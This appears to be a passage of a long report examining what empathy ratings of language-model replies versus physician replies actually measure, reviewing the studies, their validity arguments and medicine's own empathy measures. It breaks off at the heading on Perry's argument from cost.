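# What empathy evaluations of language models actually measure

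## The claim that models show more empathy than clinicians

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) showed health professionals pairs of replies to medical questions from an internet forum. One reply in each pair was by a physician and the other by ChatGPT, and the raters were not told which was which. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies.

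UC San Diego announced the result in a press release, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* quotes a blunter newspaper headline, "ChatGPT Rated as Better Than Real Doctors for Empathy, Advice." Many teams have since run similar comparisons, in which people rate the empathy of a clinician's reply and a model's reply to questions from real patients.

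Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and clinicians. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans. Both exceptions were in dermatology. To combine results from different scales, they converted each into a standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In the 2023 data, the chatbot averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale and the physicians 2.15, a gap of 1.50 points. The standard deviation is about 0.79, so the SMD is about 1.9.

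Across the 13 studies with usable numbers (a slightly different 13), the pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen clinician reply about 73% of the time. Individual results ranged from −0.99 in one of the dermatology studies to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints, so 0.87 averages very different comparisons. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and got 1.02. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports that a large online sample reproduced the 2023 result, so professionals are not the only raters who score this way.

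So the ratings are solid, at least for written replies and for the chatbots of those years, but some later accounts misreport the studies. Johnston, Barsotti and colleagues (2025), in *The hope and the hype of artificial intelligence for syncope management*, a paper about fainting, cited the 2023 study as showing that patients preferred the chatbot nearly 80% of the time, but the raters were clinicians. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an article for the website The Conversation, wrote that the 15 studies had used validated assessment tools, although the review he co-wrote found that 14 of them had not. These errors are small, but each makes the result sound closer to a patient's experience than the data are.

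### What a language model's reply is

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers train it on books, articles and websites to estimate which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, and it generates a reply one token at a time. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describe a further stage of training, in which developers use feedback to steer the model towards the kinds of answer people prefer.

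One question in the 2023 study came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. ChatGPT's reply began, "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye." Replies to worried messages are likely to begin this way, and people presumably like receiving them. The physician wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave Poison Control's phone number. On the five-point empathy scale, ChatGPT's reply averaged 4.67 and the physician's 2.33.

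### The senses of empathy

Researchers in medicine usually split empathy into parts. *Measuring empathy in OSCEs* (Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical students in staged consultations, defines three. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding another person's perspective and feelings, such as seeing that the person with bleach in an eye is mainly asking about blindness. Affective empathy is being emotionally sensitive to the person and concerned for them, as when a doctor feels a pang on reading the message. Behavioural empathy is using words and gestures that express understanding, respect and support, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", whatever the speaker understands or feels.

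People do not always mean the same thing by empathy. In *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) distinguish the everyday sense, understanding and sharing someone's feelings, from what they call therapeutic empathy, the usual sense in health care. This requires a practitioner to understand what the patient feels and communicate that understanding, but not to share the feeling. They reserve the term artificial empathy for machines, and it covers only the outward expression. Medical definitions differ on whether the clinician must share the feeling, though. *Empathy in patient care* quotes one that describes clinical empathy as the ability to observe emotions in others, feel them, and respond to them.

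A rater who reads two replies on a screen can observe only the behavioural part of empathy. The rater may infer understanding or concern from the words, but the score records a judgement about text. This report calls that judgement perceived empathy, meaning how empathic a person considers a clinician or a reply to be. If a headline describes a chatbot as "more empathetic" without specifying the sense, most readers will assume the everyday one.

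### Rating scales, reliability and validity

Ayers and colleagues measured empathy by averaging the impressions of three raters. Each rater scored "the empathy or bedside manner provided" in each reply on a five-point scale from "not empathetic" (1) to "very empathetic" (5). The researchers defended averaging the scores by comparing the task to judging figure skating, where there is no correct answer to check the judges against.

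The widely quoted percentages are the shares of replies with an average score of at least 4. Their ratio, nearly ten to one, depends a good deal on that cut-off. With the same scores and a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the shares are 85.1% for the chatbot and 19.5% for the physicians, a ratio of a little over four to one. More than half of the chatbot's replies also fell short of "empathetic".

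Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, for instance whether two people who score the same consultation independently reach the same result. Hepner and colleagues had two coders mark each emotional cue that an actor playing a patient gave and classify how the student responded. They then computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts the matches two coders would produce by luck:

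κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their coders reached 0.87 for the cues and 0.80 for the responses, both of which are high. Of the 15 studies that compared chatbots with clinicians, only three reported testing reliability.

Raters can agree with one another and still score the wrong thing, so their agreement does not establish construct validity, which is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. Suppose someone added three paragraphs on the chemistry of bleach to the physician's reply, none of which mentioned the patient's fear, and its empathy score went up. The score would be measuring length, at least in part, even if the raters agreed perfectly.

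Finally, outcome validity is how well a score predicts the result people care about, which here is patients' health. (Textbooks call roughly the same idea predictive validity, a form of criterion validity.) An empathy score would have it if, for example, patients whose doctors scored higher later had less pain than patients whose doctors scored lower. A score that predicts something important may still be of little use to the patient. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is highly reliable and its results are strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. PSA levels are often raised in men without cancer, and screening leads to needless biopsies and finds many cancers whose treatment does not improve the patient's outcome. The test remains useful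 for monitoring men after treatment.

That last detail matters for validity. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* (Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues, 2021) argues that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from an instrument's scores for a particular purpose, not to the instrument itself. The 2023 empathy scale might be adequate for finding out which replies a panel of clinicians finds warmer, but inadequate for deciding who should answer patients' messages.

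### From a higher score to healthier patients

Cook and Hatala recommend a method developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The researcher writes down every inference that leads from an observed performance to a decision and asks what evidence supports each one. For example, before a trainee's score in a simulator can justify letting the trainee treat patients, it has to reflect what the trainee did in the simulator, how the trainee would do across similar tasks, and how the trainee would do with real patients. Under this method, the argument from "raters scored the model higher" to "patients would be better off" needs six steps.

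1. The human replies represent ordinary care. The physicians of 2023 were volunteers answering strangers in public, and their replies averaged 52 words. If the result is to bear on doctors in general, a patient who writes to her own doctor must get something similar. Ayers and colleagues named their use of the forum as the study's main limitation, partly because a patient's own doctor can draw on an existing relationship.

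2. The score reflects empathy and not length or polish. This is the demand for construct validity. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, four times the length of the physicians', and Ayers and colleagues conceded that raters could have mistaken the additional length for empathy.

3. Observers rate as recipients would. The recipient is the person who asked for help. An observer is a rater who neither asked for it nor gave it, and every rater in the 15 studies was an observer. The person with bleach in an eye is frightened and reads one reply, while the observer is calm and may compare two. Hepner and colleagues draw the distinction neatly: someone outside the encounter rates the conveyance of empathy more than the experience of it.

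4. The rating survives knowing that a model wrote the reply. Ayers and colleagues blinded their raters, deleting phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" before anyone saw the replies. Someone who opens a chatbot knows what is answering. A patient who gets a message through a clinic may learn it too, since, as the 2025 review by Howcroft and colleagues points out, real-world standards require disclosure of AI involvement. The argument needs the model's advantage to persist once the recipient knows.

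5. Perceived empathy improves health. Up to here everything has concerned the replies and what people think of them. Now the argument needs a cause: patients must have less pain, or take their medicines more faithfully, because they felt understood. It is not enough that they are more satisfied, or that patients who were going to recover anyway look back on their doctors more warmly. The 2025 review starts from the premise that empathy reduces pain and anxiety, and its authors nonetheless describe the clinical relevance of the differences they measured as uncertain.

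6. It does so when a model supplies it. Suppose that a doctor's empathy does ease pain. It might work because the patient confides more and the doctor then makes a better diagnosis, or because it matters to the patient that a person cared. Whatever does the work has to be present when the sympathetic sentence comes from a model.

Ayers and colleagues hoped that good replies might lead to fewer unnecessary visits, better adherence to treatment and fewer missed appointments, and they asked for randomised trials to find out. In their review three years later, Richter and colleagues found no randomised trial that met their criteria, but still suggested that the improvements in communication "may positively influence patient experience and engagement". In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on that review, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) call empathy a proxy for what health systems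 are accountable for, such as accuracy, trust, adherence and safety, and want trials that measure these directly.

The conclusion depends on all six steps. Hawkins and colleagues make the general point that if even one inference in such an argument lacks support, the validity of the whole argument is in question. If each step had an 80% probability of being true and the steps were independent, the probability that all six were true would be only about 26% (0.8^6). Independence is a simplification and nobody has measured the 80%, but a conclusion can be rather doubtful even when each assumption behind it is plausible.

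None of this changes the ratings. The panel preferred ChatGPT's replies to the volunteers', even if forum volunteers are curter than doctors writing to their own patients. Blinded clinicians found ChatGPT's replies warm, even if recipients like a reply less once they learn where it came from. And the scores would be no less accurate if perceived empathy made patients happier without making them healthier, just as the PSA test still measures PSA in men whom screening does not help. But any one of these possibilities, if true, would remove the reason for inferring anything about patients' health from the 45.1% and 4.6% figures.

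A break also would not show that patients would be worse off with the model. ChatGPT told the person with bleach in an eye to rinse it for at least 15 minutes, a detail the physician left out, and following that advice might protect the eye regardless of its tone. But then the case for the model would rest on the quality of its advice, not on its empathy score.

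## How medicine measures a clinician's empathy

Medical researchers debated how to measure empathy long before anyone measured it in chatbots. They can ask the clinician, ask the patient, or have trained observers mark what the clinician did in a recording. These methods often give different results for the same consultation, so it matters which one a panel's rating of a chatbot resembles.

For a long time, most researchers measured clinicians' empathy by asking clinicians to rate themselves. *A Systematic Review of Empathy Development in Medical Education* (Sulzer, Wendland and Feinstein, 2016) covered 109 quantitative studies of empathy in doctors, residents and medical students, and 66 of them used only self-report. Only 18 used ratings from patients or simulated patients (people trained to play a patient), and 28 used a third party such as a teacher or trained observer.

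Sulzer and colleagues also checked whether the studies measured empathy as they had defined it. One in five gave no definition. The rest defined empathy as some mixture of thinking, feeling and acting, and in only 13% of the studies did the measure cover the same components as the definition. BJGP Life's *An empathy definition at last exposing the narcissism of small differences*, however, argues that the power of empathy "lies not in its precise definition, but in its practice". That may be good advice for a doctor seeing patients, but it doesn't help a researcher choose a questionnaire.

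### Asking the clinician

The Jefferson Scale of Empathy (JSE) is a 20-statement questionnaire for health professionals. Doctors rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 20 to 140. One statement is that the doctor tries to imagine being in the patient's shoes. Another is that emotion has no place in treating illness. That statement is reverse-scored, so agreeing with it lowers the total.

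The Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), a questionnaire for people in general, has 28 statements in four groups: taking other people's perspective, feeling concern for them, becoming distressed in tense situations, and getting caught up in the feelings of fictional characters. Some studies add up the scores from all four groups, which is odd because a doctor who becomes very distressed in emergencies then gets a higher total.

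Both questionnaires ask what doctors believe and usually do, without mentioning a particular patient. A doctor can therefore answer sincerely despite having been brusque with a patient that morning. Sulzer and colleagues also found that none of the JSE's items is about action, although its developers define empathy as understanding patients combined with a capacity to communicate that understanding. A doctor could therefore get full marks without communicating any understanding to patients.

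### Asking the patient

The Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure asks patients how good the doctor was at ten things:

1. putting them at ease
2. giving them room to tell their story
3. listening properly
4. taking an interest in the whole person
5. fully understanding their concerns
6. showing compassion
7. having a positive attitude
8. giving clear explanations
9. helping them to take control
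10. agreeing a plan of action with them

Patients rate each of ten items from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total between 10 and 50. They can also mark an item as not applicable. *Effect of facemasks on empathy and relational continuity*, a randomised trial in primary care, multiplied the average item score by ten, which keeps totals comparable when patients skip items.

On the Jefferson Scale of Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy (JSPPPE), patients rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of five statements, such as that the doctor understands their emotions or asks about their daily life. Total scores range from 5 to 35.

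Patients tend to give high marks on both the CARE and the JSPPPE. In *Integrative medicine primary care*, a survey of one practice's patients, the average CARE score was 46.8 out of 50. Katsari, Tyritidou and Domeyer (2020), in *Physicians' Self-Assessed Empathy and Patients' Perceptions of Physicians' Empathy*, gave the JSPPPE to 189 patients in a Greek hospital, and on two of the five items more than half chose the highest answer. When scores bunch near the top, a questionnaire can still be used to identify a poor doctor, but it is hard to distinguish a good one from a very good one.

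It is also unclear how many different things the CARE items measure. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, which adapted the measure for teaching, CARE's developers suggest that the first six items are mainly about the affective side of empathy and the last four about the cognitive and behavioural sides. If patients answered that way, their answers should correlate more strongly within each group than across groups. In *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018) analysed the answers of 945 Brazilian patients and found only one underlying dimension, which accounted for about 77% of the variation across all ten items.

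Two explanations fit the statistics equally well. Empathy may be one thing that all ten items measure, or the ratings may reflect the halo effect, the tendency of a good overall impression to raise ratings of every separate quality. In that case, a patient who likes the doctor ticks "excellent" for every item, including making a plan, even if the doctor did little planning.

### Coding what the clinician did

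Coders work from a recording or transcript and apply written definitions. The most detailed system for emotional talk, the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES), grew out of an experiment. *Coding patient emotional cues and concerns in medical consultations* (Zimmermann, Del Piccolo and colleagues, 2011) describes how 14 researchers, each experienced in one of ten existing coding systems, marked the same six transcripts for expressions of worry or distress. At least one researcher found distress in 186 of the patients' 431 turns, but all 14 agreed on only six.

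The new system distinguishes concerns from cues. A concern is a clear statement of a current or recent unpleasant emotion, such as "I am so worried about this constant pain". A cue is a hint of one, such as "and then the pain really stabs me". Metaphors, sighs, sudden changes of subject and repeated remarks can be cues. A clearly stated fear from more than four weeks ago can also be a cue, because a concern has to be recent.

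Written definitions were not enough to make coders agree. When four research centres applied a later draft of the definitions to their own recordings, kappa for telling cues from concerns ranged from 0.10, barely better than chance, to 0.63. Zimmermann and colleagues then made a training package, and two raters who completed it reached 0.70.

The coder classifies the clinician's reply by whether it refers explicitly to what the patient said and whether it leaves the patient room to say more or closes the subject. EACH, an international association for communication in healthcare, lists 17 subcategories within these four combinations. *Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES)* (Del Piccolo, Finset and colleagues, 2017) presents neutrality as a principle of the coding, so a code describes a reply without grading it. Researchers who want an empathy score must decide which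 codes count towards it. Hepner and colleagues chose four, covering replies that acknowledge the patient's feelings or express empathy, directly or by implication.

The Empathic Communication Coding System grades clinicians' replies. *Is Sociodemographic Status Associated with Empathic Communication and Decision Quality*, a study of diabetes consultations, used it to score each response to an opening for empathy that the patient had created, from 0 for denial to 6 for a shared experience. A doctor who tells an anxious patient "I had the same fear before my own operation" could therefore score a 6. Some patients would find that comforting, but others would find it irrelevant.

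### One remark and two scores

Suppose a woman who has had headaches for three weeks tells her doctor, "It feels as if something is growing in there." She doesn't say she is afraid, so the remark is a cue. The doctor answers, "Nothing is growing in there. Your scan is back and it's completely clear," then explains tension headaches.

A VR-CoDES coder would probably mark this reply as explicit, because the doctor repeats her words, and as reducing space, because the doctor gives information without inviting her to say more about the fear. The reply doesn't add to the doctor's score for verbal empathy, because it falls outside the four codes that Hepner and colleagues counted. But the woman has spent three weeks thinking she has a brain tumour, so she may well tick "excellent" on the CARE form when she rates how good the doctor was at fully understanding her concerns.

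Now suppose the doctor, still typing, says "That must be hard" and then waits. This reply counts as empathic because it implies empathy and leaves the woman room to say more. But she hears a stock phrase, goes home without learning what the scan found, and ticks "fair".

Something like this seems to happen in real consultations. *Which clinician responses to emotion are associated with more…* sorted clinicians' replies by the same two distinctions and compared them with patients' ratings of their care. Explicit replies that reduced space were associated with high ratings, with an odds ratio of 1.94, so the odds of a high rating were almost twice as large. Replies that left space without referring explicitly to the emotion were associated with low ratings (0.54). Giving information or advice was also associated with high ratings, and neutral or passive replies with low ones. Patients were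 rating their care, not empathy specifically, and the replies may not have caused the ratings. Patients whose worries a doctor can settle with a fact may go home happier anyway. Still, a researcher who treated "leaves space" as a synonym for "empathic" would have got these patients' preferences partly backwards.

### Doctors' scores and their patients' scores

If self-report measures empathy accurately, doctors who rate themselves as more empathic should also get higher empathy ratings from their patients. Bernardo and colleagues tested this with 51 experienced doctors at a medical centre in Sorocaba, Brazil. The doctors rated themselves on the JSE and the IRI. After their consultations, 945 of their patients filled in CARE and the JSPPPE and returned them in closed envelopes. The researchers averaged the patients' scores for each doctor and compared the averages with the doctor's own scores.

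The doctors' total JSE scores correlated at 0.23 with their patients' JSPPPE ratings and at 0.01 with the patients' CARE ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their total IRI scores correlated at 0.12 and 0.02 with the same two ratings. None of the four correlations was statistically significant.

One of the study's 18 correlations, counting the subscales, was significant. Doctors who scored higher on the JSE's perspective-taking subscale tended to get higher JSPPPE ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. Bernardo and colleagues thought this made sense because the same research group wrote both questionnaires and their wording overlaps. But with 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

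A follow-up suggests that the earlier correlation for perspective taking was due to chance. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* (Bernardo, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with 86 residents and final-year students and 566 of their patients. Total scores were again not significantly correlated, and again one subscale was, but this time it was compassionate care, at 0.24. The correlation for perspective taking had dropped to 0.01.

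"No correlation" is slightly too strong a summary, though. With only 51 doctors, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.05 and 0.48. Pooling the two Brazilian studies gives a correlation of roughly 0.18 between doctors' JSE totals and patients' JSPPPE ratings, which would just pass the significance threshold. There may be a real relationship, but it would account for only about 3% of the variation in patients' ratings, which is far too little for doctors' self-ratings to substitute for them.

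Katsari and colleagues found that doctors in a Greek hospital who rated themselves as more empathic got lower ratings from their patients, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.24 on three of four subscales. But only 17 doctors took part, so the result could easily be due to which doctors happened to work on that ward. The reported significance levels make sense only if each of the 189 patients counts as an independent observation, even though all the self-ratings came from the same 17 doctors.

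Asking doctors about a specific visit, rather than their general disposition as the JSE does, makes the comparison with patients' ratings fairer but doesn't improve agreement much. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* had both parties rate the clinician's empathy in the same consultations, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.12. On average, clinicians rated themselves too low, at about 62 compared with about 85 from their patients, and they were bad at telling which consultations had gone well.

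### Students, simulated patients and an observer in Geneva

Comparing doctors' ratings with patients' ratings cannot show how either relates to what happened in the consultation unless someone also codes it. Hepner and colleagues coded consultations by 56 volunteer medical students in Geneva during a practice objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students see simulated patients and assessors judge their performance.

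Each student spent up to 18 minutes with one of five women playing patients with headaches, dizziness, chest pain or abdominal pain. The women had rehearsed how many cues and concerns to give and how to express them. Afterwards, the student rated their own overall empathy from 1 to 10. The simulated patient also rated the student's overall empathy and filled in the JSPPPE. An experienced teacher of communication skills did both from the video. Two coders applied VR-CoDES to the students' words and graded their nonverbal communication, including eye contact, head movement, posture and tone of voice.

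The correlations below are rank correlations, which compare the order in which two measures place the students.

| What Hepner and colleagues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated patient's global rating and the same person's JSPPPE | 0.88 |
| Observer's global rating and the same person's JSPPPE | 0.89 |
| Simulated patient's JSPPPE and observer's JSPPPE | 0.63 |
| Simulated patient's global rating and observer's global rating | 0.44 |
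| Simulated patient's ratings and coded verbal empathy | 0.27 (global), 0.34 (JSPPPE) |
| Observer's ratings and coded verbal empathy | 0.56 (global), 0.41 (JSPPPE) |
| Student's own rating and simulated patient's global rating | 0.16 |
| Student's own rating and coded verbal empathy | 0.22 |

The students' self-ratings were again of little use. In the first four rows, a student's score depended heavily on who filled in the questionnaire and hardly at all on which questionnaire they used. Even with only 56 students, the gap between 0.88 and 0.63 is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

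The halo effect would produce this pattern: a rater forms one impression of the student and expresses it both as a number out of ten and as five answers. If so, the JSPPPE's five items add little to asking "how empathic was that?" But the disagreement between raters need not be error, because the simulated patient sat opposite the student while the observer watched a video. Hepner and colleagues regard the two views as complementary and suggest that simulated patients "can feel the unseen".

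Ratings correlated only weakly with coded verbal empathy. This must be partly because verbal empathy, as the coders counted it, was rare. The average student produced 1.7 empathic replies and nobody produced more than six, so one extra reply could move a student far up the ranking. Body language also mattered, correlating at 0.39 with the simulated patients' global ratings and at 0.66 with the observer's. This measure excluded facial expression because 16 of the consultations took place in masks.

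If the rank correlations are treated as ordinary correlations, the codes for words and body language together account for roughly 55% of the variation in the observer's global ratings but only about 17% in the simulated patients' ratings. At least two mundane explanations could explain this difference.

The first is that the observer, Noëlle Junod Perron, who also wrote the cases, was one of the coders of the students' words and body language. If she thought a student was warm, that impression could have influenced both her rating and her codes. Hepner and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that she did the two jobs at different times and that the coders agreed closely on body language. The agreement is some reassurance, since a second coder is unlikely to have shared all her impressions of individual students. But the two had calibrated their coding together, and their agreement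 doesn't rule out the possibility that coding influenced her ratings. Someone who spends weeks looking for nods and acknowledgements may start to rate empathy by them.

Second, one observer rated all 56 students, while each of the five simulated patients rated only some of them. If one patient rated more harshly than the others, her students would rank lower for reasons the coders couldn't find on the video. That would weaken the simulated patients' correlations even if each woman was responding to exactly what the coders counted.

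Hepner and colleagues nonetheless conclude that simulated patients and observers are valid ways to measure students' empathic behaviour, because both sets of ratings correlated significantly with a coding system that has clear definitions. They infer that the ratings must reflect some of the same behaviour as the codes. This is true, and it may be enough for giving a student feedback after a practice examination. But "significantly" means only that the correlation is probably not zero. The simulated patients' ratings had a correlation of 0.27, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.50. A medical school that failed students based on one such rating would fail many whose coded behaviour was good.

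### Whose judgement should count

These results bear on a dispute among medical education researchers about what a measure of empathy should be judged against. Bernardo and colleagues argue that patients' experience is the main part of a doctor's empathy, because patients are the ones who receive it. Sulzer and colleagues come close to this position, recommending that empathy be treated as an engagement between two people rather than a quality of one of them. On this view, a coding manual is a theory about which behaviours make patients feel understood, and patients' ratings test that theory.

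The theory has had limited support. For *There is Little or No Association Between Independently Assessed Communication Strategies* (2023), Brown, Chng and colleagues filmed 112 visits to musculoskeletal specialists and had two communication scholars score how effectively the clinicians communicated. The scholars agreed very closely with each other, but their scores were only slightly associated with patients' JSPPPE ratings (odds ratio 1.1). The association may be somewhat stronger than the title suggests. If the ratio applies to each extra point on the scholars' 36-point scale, as is usual in such analyses, a clinician who scored six points higher would have about 1.8 times the odds of a high rating. But the scholars were judging communication in general, not empathy, and Brown and colleagues leave open whether good communication is insufficient for a good experience or the measures are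 inadequate.

Those who favour coding reply that a patient's rating reflects more than the doctor's behaviour. Several studies give this some support, because they found differences in ratings that are not obviously about empathy. In the Brazilian data, private-sector patients gave their doctors an average of 43.5 on CARE, while public-sector patients gave 38.2, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Bernardo and colleagues suggest that private doctors may behave differently, but they also list waiting times, the comfort of the building and the act of paying as possible influences. They mention an Argentine survey in which public doctors scored higher, perhaps because patients expected less of them. In the study by Brown and colleagues, single patients gave lower ratings than others, and in Greece, patients who felt healthier gave slightly higher ones.

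Some of this contamination is easy to deal with. One patient's bad mood has little effect on a doctor's average over 20 patients, and if researchers assign patients to doctors at random, differences in patients' expectations and health should balance out. The effect of liking the doctor is harder to remove. If patients rate a doctor's understanding highly because she is funny, or because she found a cheap treatment, random assignment won't remove the error, since it comes from the doctor.

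Coders avoid that problem only to the extent that they stick to their definitions, and somebody had to choose those definitions. Experts designed all ten of the older systems, yet the systems barely overlapped. Del Piccolo and colleagues, who helped to develop VR-CoDES, report that strict rules can also make coders miss subtle expressions of emotion that a less formal analysis picks up. But other people can check the coding, and it identifies behaviour that teachers can teach. Telling a student to "acknowledge the fear before you give the scan result" is more useful than telling them they scored 38.

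The underlying disagreement is about what counts as empathy. CARE gives points for explaining things clearly and making a plan. Someone who thinks of empathy as a response to emotion will say that those items measure good care and that CARE is misnamed. Patients may not make that distinction. *What is clinical empathy?* (2021) asked 89 cancer patients, 95 physicians, 150 undergraduates and 152 members of the public how well each of 49 behaviours fitted their own idea of an empathic physician. The behaviours fell into three groups: relationship-oriented, emotionally involved, and conscientious and reassuring. Participants endorsed the relationship-oriented behaviours most strongly. But the last group seems a lot like what the doctor did in saying that the scan was clear, and if people consider conscientiousness part of being an empathic doctor, it is not a mistake to reward it in a questionnaire.

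In *What is empathy?*, Sanders, Dubey and colleagues (2021) also sought the views of cancer patients, because the common measures of empathy, they say, "were developed without direct input from patients". That criticism is fair for much of the field but not for CARE, whose developers drew on in-depth interviews with patients, according to Bernardo and colleagues.

*Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a systematic review of training for health professionals, found that improvements depended substantially on how researchers had measured empathy. Training fairly consistently raised self-reported empathy and performance in educational tests, but gains in the empathy that patients experienced and in routine practice were less consistent. A hospital whose staff score higher after a course therefore can't assume that its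 patients will notice a difference.

Patients' ratings are better evidence than coding of how patients experience their doctors. If a patient says she didn't feel understood, a coder cannot correct her by pointing to three acknowledgements in the transcript. In the cancer consultations, the patients' ratings were also the ones that correlated with their anxiety and satisfaction, though the correlation doesn't show which caused which. Coding is better for assessing what a clinician did or deciding what students should practise, even if nobody has settled whether the clinician must also feel the empathy he displays.

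The panel that rated ChatGPT's replies in 2023 gave global impressions of other people's exchanges. Its members were not the recipients and did not code the replies against written definitions, so the panel had neither advantage. Its method was closest to that of the observer in Geneva, but she was an experienced teacher of communication skills and could see the students' faces.

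## Empathy felt and empathy displayed

A medical student can earn credit for empathy in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) by saying "I'm sorry to hear that," but neither the simulated patient nor the examiner can check whether the student is sorry. ChatGPT can produce the same sentence, but medical educators were arguing about whether this matters long before it did.

### Marks for saying sorry

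Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020), in *‘I’m sorry to hear that’*, interviewed 19 physician associate students at two UK medical schools. One had received negative feedback after a practice clinical exam (OSCE) for showing no empathy in a situation where the student wouldn't have shown any in real life either. Another student's supervising GP complained when the student didn't tell patients "I feel sorry for you", which the student found robotic. Laughey and colleagues call the discomfort of making such statements without meaning them "empathic dissonance". They question whether OSCEs should assess empathy at all, and suggest that examiners who insist on it should limit it to a few stations, such as breaking bad news.

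A student interviewed for *Empathy in Medical Education* described saying "oh that must be really hard?" to tick a box. In *Rituals of verification*, Wear and Varley object to assessing empathy with simulated patients, because the patient isn't really worried and doesn't depend on the student, and the student is performing for an assessor. They doubt that such a performance is evidence of anything beyond outward behavior, and would rather develop students' feeling and thinking through work with narratives.

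Even if sympathetic phrases are a good thing, rewarding them on the checklist can make them useless as evidence of concern. Suppose half of all students feel concern for a patient, and that 80% of those who do say they are sorry, compared with 20% of those who don't. Hearing the phrase then raises the probability that a student is concerned from 50% to 80%. If the examiner gives a mark for the phrase and everyone learns to say it, hearing it leaves the probability at 50%. The numbers are invented, but any reward that makes unconcerned students say the phrase as often as concerned ones has this effect.

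It is less clear whether the checklist does students lasting harm. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?*, a systematic review of qualitative studies, reports that the tick-box approach damages students' ability to empathise. But its supporting quotation is the remark about dropping in "oh that must be really hard?", which shows a habit rather than a lost ability. In most of the 11 studies that discussed formal teaching, participants thought it had helped. Laughey and colleagues acknowledge that both interviewers already saw emotional resonance as central to clinical empathy. Their study is good evidence that some students dislike saying the phrase, but they didn't ask patients whether they dislike hearing it.

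### Surface acting and deep acting

*Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (Larson and Yao, 2005) is the best-known defence of acting in medicine. Larson and Yao applied the concept of emotional labour to doctors. Emotional labour means managing both what one feels and what one shows in order to present a certain image. Researchers had already studied it in flight attendants and bill collectors, following Arlie Hochschild's 1983 book *The Managed Heart*.

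Larson and Yao distinguish two techniques. In deep acting, the doctor generates the feeling and then expresses it, as a method actor does. A doctor treating the woman who fears a brain tumour might remember waiting for her own scan result. In surface acting, the doctor expresses the feeling without having it. She softens her voice and says "that must have been frightening" while thinking about something else. They prefer deep acting but accept surface acting when the doctor cannot immediately understand the patient. In the University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005), Larson says health professionals should show empathy "even when it's hard to do so."

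In HealthDay's *And the Oscar Goes to . . . Doc Brown?*, Larson recalls that the most popular obstetrician in his hometown sat down and lit a cigarette whenever he met a patient. His patients wrongly concluded that he had spent a lot of time with them. Larson tells the story to show that a simple gesture can communicate caring. It also shows that patients can be pleased with a doctor because of a false impression.

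Other defenders deny that unfelt empathy is fake. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations*, an interview study, concludes that showing empathy without investing emotionally is a necessary form of self-protection, and that clinicians shouldn't feel guilty about it. It cites a professional society's definition of clinical empathy as correctly acknowledging someone's emotional state "without experiencing that state oneself". That definition fully covers a clinician who correctly identifies a patient's emotion and displays a feeling they don't have.

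Correctly identifying what a patient feels is the hard part. Laughey and colleagues point out that a headache one person considers mild may make another fear a brain tumour. They recommend what the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern calls compassionate curiosity, an effort to find out how the particular patient sees things. A doctor who offers sympathy for a patient's pain when she is afraid of dying has failed her, whether the sympathy is sincere or convincingly performed.

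Can patients tell when a doctor is acting? The students thought so, and Laughey and colleagues cite their own earlier interviews with simulated patients, who found hollow statements easy to detect. But people who say they can spot insincerity don't know about the cases they missed, and one of the students described such a case. A patient was in tears over her cat. The clinician seemed to understand her so well that the student, who couldn't identify with her at all, thought he was amazing. When she had left the room, he laughed. The student decided that it had been "false empathy". (He may have felt something while she was crying and found it funny afterwards. The student couldn't know that either.)

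### Perry's argument from cost

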